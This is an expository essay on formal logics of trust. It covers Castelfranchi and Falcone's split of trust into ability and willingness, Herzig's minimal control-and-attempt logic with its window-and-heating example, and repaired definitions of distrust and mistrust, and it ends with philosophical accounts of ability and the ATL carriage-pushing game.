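# Competence and willingness in logics of trust, and whether trust between humans and AI agents can be verified

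## Trust as a belief about what another agent can and will do

Logics of trust are formal languages for stating exactly what it means for one agent to trust another. An agent is anything that acts, such as a person, a company or a piece of software. Computer scientists began building these logics around 2000, for systems in which many programs with different owners have to rely on one another. The same questions about trust now come up when people hand work to AI. Most of the logics break the sentence "i trusts j to do this task" into parts, where i is the truster and j is the trustee. The two most important parts are that j is able to do the task and that j is willing to do it.

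Ability and willingness can fail separately. Suppose Mara needs a lift to the airport at five in the morning. Her neighbour Tom would gladly take her, but he can't drive. Her colleague Ines has a car and drives every day, but she said yes only to end the call quickly, and she will be asleep at five. Mara misses her flight either way, but the two failures need different remedies, since driving lessons might have helped Tom but not Ines.

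The theory behind most of this work comes from Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone, of Italy's National Research Council. Castelfranchi and Falcone (1998), in *Principles of trust for MAS* (the letters stand for multi-agent systems), describe trust as a mental state made of goals and beliefs, and the decision to act on it as a bet. They extended the account in 2001. The logician Andreas Herzig condenses it into four conditions. According to Herzig, in *A minimal logic of trust*, i trusts j to perform an action in order to achieve some result when:

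- i has the result as a goal;
- i believes that j's performing the action would bring the result about;
- i believes that j is able to perform the action;
- i believes that j is willing to perform it.

The first of the four conditions is about i's goals, and the other three begin with "i believes". So whether Mara trusts Ines depends only on Mara's goals and beliefs, not on how Ines actually drives or what she plans to do at five in the morning.

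Castelfranchi and Falcone's own list, in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability* (2000), also includes a belief that the trustee will persist in the intention and a belief that the trustee is self-confident, because, they argue, it is hard to trust people who don't trust themselves. The truster must have goals and beliefs, but the trustee need not. The truster only has to believe that a tool will do what she needs. When the trustee has a mind, that expectation becomes a belief about willingness.

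Many philosophers would object that trust proper requires a trustee who can act from goodwill or respond to commitments, so people can rely on an AI system, as they rely on a chair, without trusting it. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) reviews this position alongside evidence about how people talk. Participants in one experiment found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". That doesn't refute the philosophers, since people may be mistaken, and the logics still need a substantive definition of willingness that a machine could satisfy.

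### Why the relation has four places

A formal account of trust needs to specify the action as well as the truster and trustee. Herzig points out that a patient who trusts her physician to treat her flu does not necessarily trust the same physician to repair her car, so the simplest formalization, a relation between truster and trustee alone, is not enough. The action can also be refraining from something. For example, Herzig trusts TousAntiCovid, the French contact-tracing app, to store his contacts of fifteen minutes or more and not to reveal his position to the police, but he does not trust it to give advice about vaccines.

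Some philosophers think this gets the order wrong, and that trusting someone is more basic than trusting them to do a particular thing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* covers the dispute. Paul Faulkner points to infants, who trust their mothers without any task in mind. Jacopo Domenicucci and Richard Holton compare trust to love, since hardly anyone analyses Antony's love for Cleopatra as love for the sake of some particular thing. Katherine Hawley's view suggests a reply, which is that trusting someone in general means relying on them to meet whatever commitments they may have. That reply is harder to apply to infants. But anyone who wants to test whether trust in an agent is justified has to say what the agent is supposed to do.

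The trust relation needs a fourth place for the truster's goal, in addition to the truster, trustee and action, to distinguish trust from prediction. Mara may be certain that a colleague will drink coffee after lunch, but she doesn't trust him to do it, because nothing she wants depends on it.

Things can also go wrong when the trusted agent is able and willing to act. *Prolegomena for a logic of trust and reputation*, by Herzig, Lorini, Castelfranchi and colleagues, gives the example of a customer who trusts a seller to send a product. The customer wants the product and believes that the seller can send it, that the seller intends to send it, and that sending it will get it to the customer. A postal strike makes the last belief false, even though the seller can still send the product and still intends to. Herzig and colleagues say that an agent has "power" when its action, once performed,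 produces the goal, and the seller lacks this during the strike. Mara faces the same risk if the motorway is closed.

### Dependence, risk and believing without knowing

A truster depends on another person when she relies on that person's action to achieve a goal. Castelfranchi and Falcone distinguish strong dependence, where the truster needs the trustee, from weak dependence, where she could manage alone but would do better to rely on the trustee. Mara could take a night bus, so she depends on Ines only weakly.

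*Grounding Human Machine Interdependence Through Dependence and Trust Networks* (2022), a later paper from the institute where Castelfranchi and Falcone developed their theory, defines believed dependence as an agent's belief that it lacks the power to reach a goal and that another agent has that power. An agent with this belief already holds the competence half of trust, but the belief implies nothing about the other agent's willingness. For example, Mara can be quite sure that she can't get to the airport by herself and that Ines could take her, but have no idea whether Ines will get up to take her.

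A truster also runs a risk. If a guarantee existed that the trustee would come through, trust would be unnecessary, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* entry has it. Castelfranchi and Falcone agree that some uncertainty always remains, and Herzig sums up their position in the phrase "believing without knowing". The difference matters because nobody can know something false, whereas people believe false things all the time. Mara can trust Ines wholeheartedly at midnight and be wrong. (One proposal for verifying trust between humans and AI agents defines trust through knowledge instead.)

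Even if trust is an uncertain belief about what somebody will do, Castelfranchi and Falcone argue that a probability can't replace it, because any estimate of that probability has to be based on other beliefs about the person. They are answering the economist Oliver Williamson, who argued that in commerce the word "trust" adds nothing to a calculation of risk. In their example, an anxious father, Mr Brown, has a daughter who is out with a boy from his son's school. He will ask his son about the boy's character and upbringing rather than the probability that the boy will harm her.

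They don't reject numbers altogether. Their degree of trust multiplies the strengths of the truster's separate beliefs, each between 0 and 1:

degree of trust = opportunity × ability × intention × persistence

"Opportunity" covers outside conditions such as traffic, and is set at 1 in this example. Suppose Tom has now had a few driving lessons. Mara gives him 0.5 for ability, 1 for intention and 0.9 for persistence. She gives Ines 0.9 for ability, 0.5 for intention and 1 for persistence. Both score 0.45 overall. Enough lessons to lift Tom's ability to 0.9 would raise his score to 0.81, while perfecting Ines's driving would raise hers only to 0.5. Offering Ines money for petrol might work better, because if it raised her intention to 0.9, she too would reach 0.81. A truster who had only the overall scores could not see this difference between them, which is the most persuasive part of the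 case against a single number.

The multiplication assumes that the factors are independent, as Castelfranchi and Falcone acknowledge. Their own self-confidence condition gives a reason to doubt this, because people who suspect they can't do something are more likely to back out. When ability and willingness rise and fall together, the chance of getting both is higher than the product.

The truster also can't decide what to do from a degree of trust alone. She has to compare it with what she stands to lose, and Castelfranchi and Falcone allow for a damage so great that she refuses to take the risk, however unlikely the damage and however large the possible gain. Mara might accept 0.81 for a weekend away but not for a court hearing.

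Some philosophers deny that trust requires belief. Parents sometimes lend a teenager the family car while suspecting that he will abuse the favour, because they hope the gesture will make him more responsible. Philosophers call this "therapeutic trust". On Castelfranchi and Falcone's definition, these parents rely on their son but do not yet have the attitude of trust. That seems a fair description, but it rests on a choice about how to use the word "trust", which a defender of therapeutic trust can reject.

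### Trust, trustworthiness and reputation

Trust is an attitude of the truster, whereas a trustee is trustworthy if it is actually able and willing, whether or not anyone believes it. Herzig recalls that during the COVID-19 pandemic, many citizens didn't trust contact-tracing apps, even though experts judged many of them trustworthy by privacy standards. He uses the case against European Union policy on "trustworthy AI", which in his reading rests on the assumptions that people will trust a system once it deserves trust, and that trust is good in itself. He points out that distrust is often the better attitude.

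*Trust should correspond to Trustworthiness* (Centeio Jorge, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2021) treats trust as one agent's belief about another's trustworthiness and calls it appropriate when the belief is accurate. For example, a truster over-trusts an agent by letting it drive when it lacks the skill, and under-trusts it by refusing to let it drive when it is competent. Over-trust is more dangerous because it can lead to a crash, while under-trust means only that the truster has to walk.

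Everett and colleagues distinguish trusting behaviour from both the attitude of trust and the judgement of trustworthiness behind it. They cite a cross-cultural study in which participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but revised their own judgements by about the same amount after advice from either. Measuring only behaviour would have missed this difference in stated trust.

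Leeftink, Abbink Spaink and colleagues, in *A Computational Model of Trustworthiness*, object that the line between trust and trustworthiness isn't this clear. They argue that trustworthiness is subjective too, because the truster attributes it to the trustee. They are partly right, since trustworthiness does vary with the truster. Ines might get up at five for her sister and not for Mara, and Centeio Jorge and colleagues account for this by defining a trustee's trustworthiness relative to a particular truster. But whether Ines would get up for Mara is still a fact about Ines, and Mara can be mistaken about it. The trustworthiness Mara attributes to her is *perceived* trustworthiness.

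Reputation is like trust, except that the belief is held by a group instead of an individual. Herzig, Lorini and colleagues define it as a group's belief that an agent has the capability, the power and the willingness to perform an action that serves a goal of the group. A group belief is one that the members publicly accept, though they may not all hold it privately. For example, everyone at an office, including Mara, may know that Ines is considered reliable there, even if Mara herself doesn't believe it.

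Practical reputation systems usually record much less. Herzig and colleagues compared six definitions of reputation, and only their own included both the agent's capability and its intention. The definition behind eBay's ratings included neither, so a buyer who sees a poor score can't tell whether the seller packs badly or never meant to send the parcel.

### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Psychologists who study organisations mostly use another scheme, from *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), which has three grounds for finding someone trustworthy. Ability is the set of skills that gives a person influence in some domain. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the truster, apart from any selfish profit motive. Integrity is keeping to principles that the truster finds acceptable.

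Ability corresponds to Castelfranchi and Falcone's competence. Benevolence and integrity both fall under willingness but differ in motive. A colleague may drive Mara because he likes her, or because he keeps his promises. Castelfranchi and Falcone instead divide willingness into forming an intention and sticking to it, and do not specify the motive.

The two schemes don't correspond. A taxi driver who comes at five for the fare is willing in Castelfranchi and Falcone's sense. He doesn't need to be benevolent, since the definition of benevolence excludes the profit motive, and he may not need much integrity if he is paid on arrival. Leeftink and colleagues suggest reading willingness as benevolence, but then the driver would not count as willing.

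Which of the two is better depends on what the truster wants to know. To predict one ride, she needs to know whether the driver will come. Motive matters when circumstances change, such as when another passenger offers double the fare. Centeio Jorge (2026), in *Modelling Artificial Trust for Effective Human-AI Teamwork*, argues that no short list of inner traits is enough for every task. If success depends only on being somewhere on time, punctuality may be the only trait that counts. Centeio Jorge also found that people in teams with artificial agents often chose tasks by weighing rewards against effort and time, so willingness depends partly on the situation and not only on the person's character.

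### Possible situations and model checking

Expressing this in logic requires a way to write "Mara believes that". The standard method, which goes back to Jaakko Hintikka in 1962, starts from a set of possible situations, each of which settles every relevant fact. Logicians call these situations possible worlds. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modal Logic* entry, they can be stages of a process, states of information or bare points in a graph, among other things.

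Ines is either able or unable, and either willing or unwilling, which gives four situations. Mara's information rules some of them out. The belief operator is written B with the agent's name attached, and "Mara believes p" is true when p holds in every situation that Mara considers possible. The table applies this rule, assuming that Mara wants to catch her flight and believes that a lift would get her there. It uses Herzig's distinction between mistrust, where the truster lacks information, and distrust, where she believes that the trustee will let her down.

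| Situations Mara considers possible | Believes Ines able | Believes Ines willing | Attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| able and willing | yes | yes | trust |
| able and willing; able and unwilling | yes | no | mistrust, over willingness |
| able and willing; unable and willing | no | yes | mistrust, over ability |
| able and unwilling | yes | no: believes her unwilling | distrust |

The rule does not require the real situation to be among those Mara considers possible. If she has ruled out everything except "able and willing" but Ines is in fact unwilling, her trust in Ines is mistaken. The operator for knowledge works the same way but also requires that the real situation is never ruled out, so what an agent knows is true. Both operators idealise the agent. Whatever follows logically from Mara's beliefs holds in every situation she considers possible, so she counts as believing it, however long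 the proof.

A logician can now ask two questions about a formula. One is whether it is satisfiable, meaning that some arrangement of situations would make it true. "Mara believes that Ines is willing, and Ines is not willing" is satisfiable, because the case just described makes it true. If "knows" replaces "believes", no arrangement makes the formula true. These answers depend on the concepts of belief and knowledge, not on any facts about Mara and Ines.

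The other question is whether a formula holds in one given arrangement that describes a system. Model checking answers this automatically. Edmund Clarke, Allen Emerson and Joseph Sifakis received the 2007 Turing Award for the method, which electronics engineers use to test complex designs. Given the second row of the table and the formula "Mara believes that Ines is willing", a model-checking program goes through the two situations Mara considers possible, finds the one in which Ines is able but unwilling, and reports that the formula is false. It can also return that situation as a counterexample to show the user why.

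The checker takes the model as given. If whoever built Mara's model left out the situation in which Ines stays in bed, the program will report that Mara believes Ines is willing, which is correct for that model.

The other obstacle is the models' size. Each yes-or-no fact doubles the number of possible situations, so twenty facts give 1,048,576. Model checking is generally easier to compute than satisfiability, but Herzig notes that the usual models for belief and for action are already too big to manage, even before anyone combines them to define trust. He cut down the logic of action until the models were small enough to check.

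## Ability and willingness in the simplest logic of trust

Herzig started from seeing-to-it-that logic, or stit logic, which philosophers have used since the 1980s to analyse what it means for an agent to bring something about. In stit logic the future branches into many possible histories, and an agent's choice at any moment rules some of them out. *Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories* (Balbiani, Herzig and Troquard, 2007) says that an agent sees to it that a statement is true when the statement holds in every history that the agent's current choice leaves open. For example, if Ines gets into her car at half past four, she rules out the histories in which she sleeps until seven. She sees to it that Mara reaches the airport only if Mara gets there in all the remaining histories.

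These branching structures are typically infinite, which makes model checking infeasible. Herzig, Lorini and Perrotin's *A Computationally Grounded Logic of ‘Seeing-to-it-that’* avoids this problem by replacing the histories with a finite record of who controls which facts and who is trying to change them. The minimal logic of trust simplifies their logic and adds belief.

### Control and attempt

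Herzig describes a situation by a list of true statements. Some are plain facts, such as h, "the heating is on", and w, "the window is closed". Others concern the agents:

- c1w means that agent 1 controls w, so agent 1 is able to change whether the window is closed;
- t1w means that agent 1 attempts to change w.

Any statement missing from the list is false. Logicians call such a list a valuation.

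A fact changes truth value exactly when at least one agent both controls it and attempts to change it. If two agents do this at the same moment, the fact still changes only once. Once it changes, all attempts to change it end. Otherwise, they continue. Agents never gain or lose control of a fact.

The logic expresses this with two operators. For any statement φ, Xφ means that φ will be true at the next step. □φ means that φ is true under every combination of attempts by the agents, with the facts and the controls held fixed.

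### The window and the heating

In Herzig's example, two agents are in a room with the window open and the heating off. The valuation is {t1h, t1w, c1h, c2w}. Agent 1 is trying to change both the heating and the window but controls only the heating. Agent 2 controls the window but isn't trying to change either.

The heating comes on because agent 1 controls it and tries to change it. The window stays open because agent 1 tries to close it but doesn't control it, while agent 2 controls it but doesn't try to close it. The next valuation is {h, t1w, c1h, c2w}. Applying the rule again changes nothing, so agent 1 will keep trying to close the window forever.

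This small room happens to contain all four combinations of ability and willingness.

| Agent and task | Able | Willing | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1, heating | yes | yes | the heating comes on |
| Agent 1, window | no | yes | the window stays open and agent 1 keeps trying |
| Agent 2, window | yes | no | the window stays open |
| Agent 2, heating | no | no | agent 2 contributes nothing; the heating comes on because of agent 1 |

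The window will in fact stay open, but this isn't inevitable. Two agents and two facts allow four possible attempts, and so sixteen combinations of attempts. The window closes in the eight combinations in which agent 2 tries to change it. So X¬w ("at the next step the window is not closed") is true, but □X¬w is false. Herzig lists □X¬w as true, but for a version of the valuation that leaves out c2w, where nobody controls the window and so no combination of attempts will close it.

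### Trust in terms of control and attempt

An action, for Herzig, consists of some facts that the agent changes and some that the agent leaves as they are. Either set may be empty. He can then define every part of Castelfranchi and Falcone's account of trust (∧ means "and", → means "if … then", and Bᵢ means "i believes that"):

- Can(j, act): j controls all the facts that the action changes and all those it leaves alone.
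- Will(j, act): j attempts to change all the facts that the action changes, and none of those it leaves alone.
- Causes(j, act, φ) = □((Can(j, act) ∧ Will(j, act)) → φ). Whatever anyone attempts, φ is true if j can and will perform the action.
- Goal(i, φ) = Bᵢ □(Prefᵢ → φ). Here Prefᵢ is a formula that describes the futures i prefers, and i believes that φ holds in all of them.
- Trust(i, j, act, φ) = Goal(i, φ) ∧ Bᵢ Causes(j, act, φ) ∧ Bᵢ Can(j, act) ∧ Bᵢ Will(j, act).

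Suppose Mara is also in the room. She wants the heating on and the window closed, and she knows exactly what the situation is. She trusts agent 1 to turn on the heating because she believes that agent 1 controls it and is trying to change it, and that this attempt will turn it on whatever anyone else attempts. She trusts neither agent to close the window.

If Mara's beliefs about a trustee j are true, she gets what she wants, φ. When Causes is true, "if j can and will perform the action, then φ" holds for every combination of attempts, including the one the agents are actually making. Since j can and will perform the action, φ follows. In this logic, every disappointment therefore comes from a false belief about the trustee's ability or willingness, or about what the action would cause. The same reasoning applies within each situation that Mara considers possible, so anyone who trusts is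 also certain of success.

That guarantee is demanding, because φ has to result no matter what the other agents attempt. Suppose the heating is now on, and agent 2 has decided to close the window. Mara wants both the heating on and the window closed at the next step. She can't trust agent 2 to achieve this by closing the window, because agent 1 could switch the heating off at the same moment. This holds even if Mara is certain that agent 1 won't, since the □ in Causes covers every attempt agent 1 might make, including those she has ruled out. A truster in Herzig's logic therefore can't take for granted that third parties will behave normally, as people usually do when they rely on somebody.

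### Refraining, and not knowing how things stand

Herzig's definition also has to cover refraining, as with the contact-tracing app. An agent is willing to leave a fact unchanged if it doesn't attempt to change it. That seems right for an app, but it is a weak condition for a person. Someone asleep next to a closed window that she controls counts as willing to keep it closed under this definition. In the fuller logic of Herzig, Lorini and Perrotin, an agent who doesn't attempt to change something is indifferent to it and need not want to keep it as it is.

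Refraining also requires control. If Herzig believed that the app could not reveal his position, he could not trust it to refrain from doing so, because it would fail the ability condition. This fits the idea that a guarantee makes trust unnecessary.

The logic has more trouble when the truster doesn't know the current state of things. Mara has left for work and can't remember whether she closed the window. Agent 2 is still at home and will make sure it is closed. To do so, agent 2 must change w if the window is open and leave w alone if it is closed. No single action in Herzig's sense results in a closed window in both cases. Mara therefore can't trust agent 2 to do the job, although agent 2 is certain to do it.

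*A simple logic of trust based on propositional assignments* (Herzig, Lorini and Moisan, 2013) presents a forerunner of the minimal logic that handles this case easily. Its actions set a fact to true or false. Setting w to true closes an open window and does nothing to a closed one, so one action is enough.

Feuillade, Herzig and Seifeddine's *Trust-based Personal Information Management in SOA* applies actions of this kind to a professional social network. (SOA stands for service-oriented architecture, in which programs offer services to one another.) A user, Bob, wants to get Alice's CV with a certified letter of recommendation while staying anonymous. Trust fails for the copy that Alice offers because nobody has certified the letter. It also fails if Bob collects the documents himself, because Alice's former employer will want to know who is asking. A professional company meets all of Bob's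 requirements. The program doesn't recommend an option, but it warns him that the company charges ten euros. Bob also learns why trust fails in the first two cases, which he could not have learned from a score.

Feuillade and colleagues distinguish "i is able to set p to true" from "i is going to set p to true", and the second implies the first. They have no separate symbol for trying. Their condition for willingness is that the agent is going to perform the action if it is able to, which is trivially true of any agent that is unable. Tom, who would love to drive Mara but can't, therefore counts as willing, and so does a neighbour who can't drive and would refuse anyway. Feuillade and colleagues reply that this is harmless because trust also requires ability and so fails in both cases. They are right about trust, but a truster who is considering paying for driving lessons needs to tell Tom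 from the neighbour, and Herzig's attempt statements let her do so.

### Trustees who lack control

The minimal logic has the same kind of gap in a different place. Agent 1 doesn't control the window, and □ never changes who controls what, so the condition "agent 1 can and will close the window" is false for every combination of attempts. An if-then statement with a false condition counts as true, so Causes(agent 1, close the window, φ) is true for any φ, including "the window is closed", "the window is open" and statements unrelated to the window.

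But Causes was supposed to capture the trustee's power, which the seller lacked during the postal strike. Feuillade and colleagues illustrate the difference between power and capability with a person who has the power to lift a fifty-kilo weight but can't do so now because no such weight is at hand. Intuitively, a small child lacks this power, but by Herzig's definition both the person and the child have it as long as there is no weight in the room.

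The "no harm" reply works here too, provided the trustee is a single agent, because trust requires a belief in the trustee's ability, and Causes is no longer trivially true once the trustee has control. But Herzig also proposes an extension to groups, in which a group causes φ if at least one of its members does. Suppose the group consists of agents 1 and 2, and the action is switching on the heating. Agent 2 doesn't control the heating, so agent 2 trivially "causes" the window to close by switching on the heating, and therefore so does the group.

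Herzig doesn't define what makes a group able or willing. If one able and willing member is enough, agent 1 makes the pair both able and willing. Mara, whose beliefs about all this are true, would then trust the pair to close the window by switching on the heating, and the window would stay open. The proof that true beliefs lead to success would no longer work. One could repair it by requiring a single member to meet all three conditions, but then trusting a group would amount to trusting one of its members.

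Inevitable outcomes cause a different problem. Suppose nobody controls the window and Mara knows it. The window will stay open in every possible future, including any she prefers, so by Herzig's definition its staying open is one of her goals. Agent 1 also "causes" it to stay open by turning on the heating. Mara therefore trusts agent 1 to turn on the heating in order that the window stay open, although she would like it closed. Stit logicians dealt with this long ago by adding a "deliberative" version of their operator, which requires that the outcome not be inevitable. Adding the same requirement to Causes would block the result, and Herzig's formal language can already express it.

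### Distrust and mistrust

Mistrust, which for Herzig is a lack of information, usually comes from never having dealt with the trustee, and it leads the truster to find out more. Distrust usually follows bad experiences and leads her to stay away. His formulas are:

- Distrust(i, j, act, φ) = Goal(i, φ) ∧ Bᵢ(Causes(j, act, φ) ∧ Can(j, act) ∧ ¬Will(j, act))
- Mistrust(i, j, act, φ) = Goal(i, φ) ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Causes(j, act, φ) ∧ Can(j, act) ∧ Will(j, act))

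The formulas don't match the descriptions. In the room example, Mara distrusts agent 2 to close the window because she believes that agent 2 is able but unwilling to close it. She is just as certain that agent 1 will fail to close it, but she doesn't distrust agent 1, because the formula for distrust requires a belief that the trustee is able, and agent 1 is unable. She does mistrust agent 1, even though she knows everything about the room, because she doesn't believe that agent 1 can and will close the window. A program that used these formulas to decide when to look for more information would keep investigating an agent that it already knew to be incompetent.

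Distrust also entails mistrust. If Mara distrusts agent 2, then agent 2 is unwilling in every situation she considers possible. Herzig assumes that beliefs are consistent, so Mara considers at least one situation possible, and "Causes and Can and Will" is false there. She therefore doesn't believe it, and so doesn't trust agent 2. Mistrust as Herzig defines it is having the goal and not trusting, and Mara has the goal, so she mistrusts agent 2.

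The formulas would match the descriptions if distrust were the belief that at least one of the three conditions fails, and mistrust were having no belief either way about whether all three hold. To compare the two versions, assume that the truster has the goal and has no doubt that the action would achieve it. That leaves the same four situations as for Ines. The truster considers at least one of them possible, so she could be in any of fifteen states of belief.

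| Attitude | States of belief, Herzig's formulas | States of belief, repaired formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 1 | 1 |
| Distrust | 1 | 7 |
| Mistrust | 14, including the 1 that is also distrust | 7 |

With the repaired formulas, every state of belief falls under exactly one attitude. This also agrees better with how philosophers describe trust. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Trust*, it is uncontroversial that trust and distrust exclude each other and that one can be neutral between them.

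Other writers use the words differently. *Trust Logics and Their Horn Fragments* (Nygren 2015) reports that for Castelfranchi and Falcone, distrust is a judgement that the trustee is incapable or unwilling, so it does cover incompetence. They reserve "mistrust" for a trustee who is able and willing to do the opposite of what the truster wants, and use "lack of trust" for having no opinion. But Nygren's formula for lack of trust has the same form as Herzig's formula for mistrust, so it too is true of people who have made up their minds against the trustee.

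### What simplicity buys

The main reason to accept these limitations is computational. Balbiani and colleagues showed that in stit logic, even without operators for time, deciding whether a formula is satisfiable is NEXPTIME-complete as soon as there are two agents. Such problems take exponential time in the worst case. With one agent the problem is only NP-complete, but trust between agents needs two. Adding "next" and "until" makes the problem even harder, and once the logic covers actions by groups, no program can decide every case.

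The minimal logic without belief is easier to compute with. Since □ means "for every combination of attempts", it works like "for all" applied to a set of yes-or-no statements. Herzig concludes from this that satisfiability and model checking are both PSPACE-complete. A computer can solve such problems with memory that grows only polynomially with the input, though it may need a very long time. It can try the combinations of attempts one at a time, reusing the same memory. Herzig conjectures that adding belief makes satisfiability no harder.

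The results for closely related logics are firmer. Herzig, Lorini and Perrotin proved that model checking is PSPACE-complete in their fuller logic. In *DL-PA and DCL-PC* (2014), Balbiani, Herzig and colleagues found that an earlier proof was inadequate and proved that both problems are PSPACE-complete in a logic of assignments like the one Feuillade and colleagues used.

Without belief, every formula of the minimal logic can also be translated into a plain statement about facts, controls and attempts. In a room with two agents, for instance, □X¬w means only that the window is open and neither agent controls it. Herzig's axiom for attempts conflicts with his rule for the next step, so anyone who programs the translation should be careful with the axiom. If agent 1 is trying in vain to close the window and agent 2 closes it, agent 1 keeps trying according to the axiom but stops according to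 the rule.

### What simplicity costs

In Herzig's logic, control and attempt concern only single facts, so nobody can see to it that one of two things happens without seeing to it that a particular one does. Suppose Mara books a flight, and the airline will give her either an aisle seat or a window seat. In stit logic, she sees to it that she gets one or the other without determining which, but in Herzig's logic she would have to bring about one in particular. A modeller could add a new fact, "Mara has a seat", but would then have to state separately how it relates to the facts about aisle and window seats.

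Goals also can't be about beliefs. The logic can express Mara's trust that Ines will pick her up, but not her trust that Ines will let her know when she is on her way, because that goal is about what Mara will believe. This rules out most trust in sources of information. Feuillade and colleagues worked around a similar problem by treating each item of knowledge as a plain fact, such as "Bob knows Alice's test score", but they then had to add rules to make these facts behave like knowledge.

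Perhaps the biggest loss in the minimal logic is that agents cannot change what other agents are able or willing to do. In the fuller logic, agents can control each other's attempts. If agent 1 has authority over agent 2 and orders it to close the window, agent 2 starts trying at the next step, and the window is closed one step later. Herzig and colleagues also use that logic to model Ulysses and the sirens. The sirens can make Ulysses want to swim to their island, so he has himself tied to the mast beforehand. When they do, he is willing to go but no longer able. In the minimal logic, an agent that is unwilling at the start stays unwilling, so Mara could never persuade anyone by asking.

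This logic does not explain control. The modeller makes agent 1 able to turn on the heating by writing c1h into the valuation, without specifying what agent 1 would have to do or know to succeed. Logics of strategic ability try to fill this gap by defining ability as having a plan that works.

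## What counts as competence

Mara's belief that Ines can get her to the airport may be worth a lot or almost nothing, depending on what "can" means. The simplest proposal is that a person can do something if she does it in at least one possible situation that fits the relevant facts about her, such as her training and health.

### Luck and guarantees

The philosopher Anthony Kenny argued in 1975 that ability is not a kind of possibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives his example of a hopeless darts player who hits the bullseye once in a lifetime. Hitting it was possible, since he did it, but he doesn't have the ability. Mandelkern (2024) reports in *Week 1*, the notes for a seminar on ability, that Kenny also admitted he couldn't spell "seize". He guessed and was right half the time, so nobody who needed the word spelled correctly should have relied on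 him.

Defenders of the proposal can answer these examples by giving up the rule that whatever people do, they can do. Kenny's example of the playing cards is harder to answer. From a face-down pack, Kenny can pick a card that is either red or black, since any card will do. But he can't pick a red card on request, nor a black one. If it is possible that he picks a red or black card, then in some possible situation he picks one, and that card is either red or black. So it is possible that he picks a red card, or it is possible that he picks a black one. This inference is valid even in the weakest standard modal logic. If ability were possibility, Kenny would therefore have at least one of the two abilities he lacks.

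Mark Brown replied in 1988 with a stricter definition that still uses possible situations. For Brown, someone can bring about a result if some action open to her would assure it, meaning that the result holds in every situation the action might lead to. Taking any card assures that it is red or black, but no choice of card assures that it is red or assures that it is black. The hopeless darts player has no throw that assures a bullseye, so hitting it once doesn't make him able to hit it.

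A truster would like a guarantee, but Mandelkern (2024) objects in *Week 2* that Brown's definition gets "can't" wrong. A good darts player often hits the bullseye, but none of her throws guarantees it, so by Brown's definition she can't hit it, which few people would say about her. In ordinary speech, "can" seems to imply reliable success and "can't" reliable failure, so neither clearly applies to someone who succeeds only some of the time. The lack of a guarantee therefore doesn't show that a trustee is incompetent.

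One way to fill the gap is to count successes. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's simplified version of the philosopher Jaster's view, an agent has the ability to do something if she succeeds in a high enough proportion of the relevant situations in which she intends to do it. The probabilistic logic PRTL* also measures competence by degrees, as the trustee's chance of success if it adopts its best permitted intention.

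### Skill and opportunity

Another tradition, going back to David Hume, defines ability through trying. Ines can do something when she would do it if she tried. This should appeal to anyone who wants to divide trust into ability and willingness because, under this definition, an able agent who tries will succeed.

The best-known counterexample is Keith Lehrer's. He imagines having a pathological aversion to small red sweets, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. If he chose to take one, he would take it, but he cannot choose to. The definition counts him as able, which seems wrong. This result is acceptable in a logic of trust as long as the aversion counts against his willingness, since he is then not trustworthy whether or not he counts as able.

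A good golfer who tries an easy putt and misses is surely still able to hole putts like that. This is a problem for the view that being able to do something means you would do it if you tried. The usual reply separates general ability from specific ability. A trained tennis player who is miles from a court and has no racquet still has the general ability to serve. She has the specific ability only when she is on court with a racquet and ball and nothing stands in her way. The golfer likewise has the general ability to hole easy putts, even if she lacked the specific ability this time.

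A truster who wants something done needs a trustee with the specific ability to do it, which requires both skill and opportunity. A good track record is mainly evidence of skill. *Formal Specification of Actual Trust in Multiagent Systems* (Akintunde, Yazdanpanah and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an autonomous delivery vehicle that has completed its past deliveries but now has a low battery.

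The trust logics treat opportunity as part of ability. In *Trust in complex actions*, Bourdon, Feuillade and colleagues require the truster to believe that the action is executable, which they call the external condition. This condition is distinct from the trustee's power, which the seller lacked during the postal strike. The external condition doesn't separate skill from opportunity. A good serve is not executable for a champion who has no racquet, nor for a beginner who has one but lacks the skill.

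The external condition is more demanding for tasks with several steps. Suppose Ines has to borrow her sister's car and then drive Mara to the airport. Bourdon and colleagues require that the second step be executable however the first one turns out. If the car might have an empty tank, the whole task doesn't count as executable, even though Ines might succeed.

How much competence a truster should demand also depends on how often she will rely on the trustee. Kikkert, in *Ability's Two Dimensions of Robustness*, distinguishes control over an act, which rules out lucky success, from the availability of the act across different circumstances. For one lift on a clear morning, Mara needs Ines to control the car in those conditions. If Mara plans to rely on Ines all winter, Ines must also be able to drive in snow and fog.

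### Strategies that work whatever the others do

What an action achieves often depends on what other agents do at the same time. Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman introduced alternating-time temporal logic, or ATL, in 1997 to reason about such cases. A model in ATL consists of the possible states of a system, the actions open to each agent in each state, and the state that results from each combination of actions. A strategy is a rule that tells an agent what to do in every state. The central formula is ⟪A⟫Xφ, where A is a group of agents. It is true in a given state when:

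there is a joint strategy for A such that, whatever the agents outside A do, φ is true in the next state.

Replacing X ("next") with F or G gives the corresponding formulas for "sooner or later" and "always from now on".

Jamroga (2015), in *Logical Methods for Specification and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems*, uses a game in which two robots push a carriage around a loop with positions 0, 1 and 2. Each robot either pushes or waits. If only robot 1 pushes, the carriage moves one place forward, from 0 to 1, from 1 to 2 or from 2 to 0. If only robot 2 pushes, it moves one place back. If both push or both wait, it stays where it is. Starting from position 0, the carriage ends up in these positions:

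| | Robot 2 pushes | Robot 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 pushes | 0 | 1 |
| Robot 1 waits | 2 | 0 |

Robot 1 can secure a result by itself exactly when every entry in some row gives that result. Neither row contains only 1s, so ⟪robot 1⟫X(position 1) is false. Together, the robots can choose any cell. If robot 1 pushes and robot 2 waits, the result is position 1, so ⟪robot 1, robot 2⟫X(position 1) is true.

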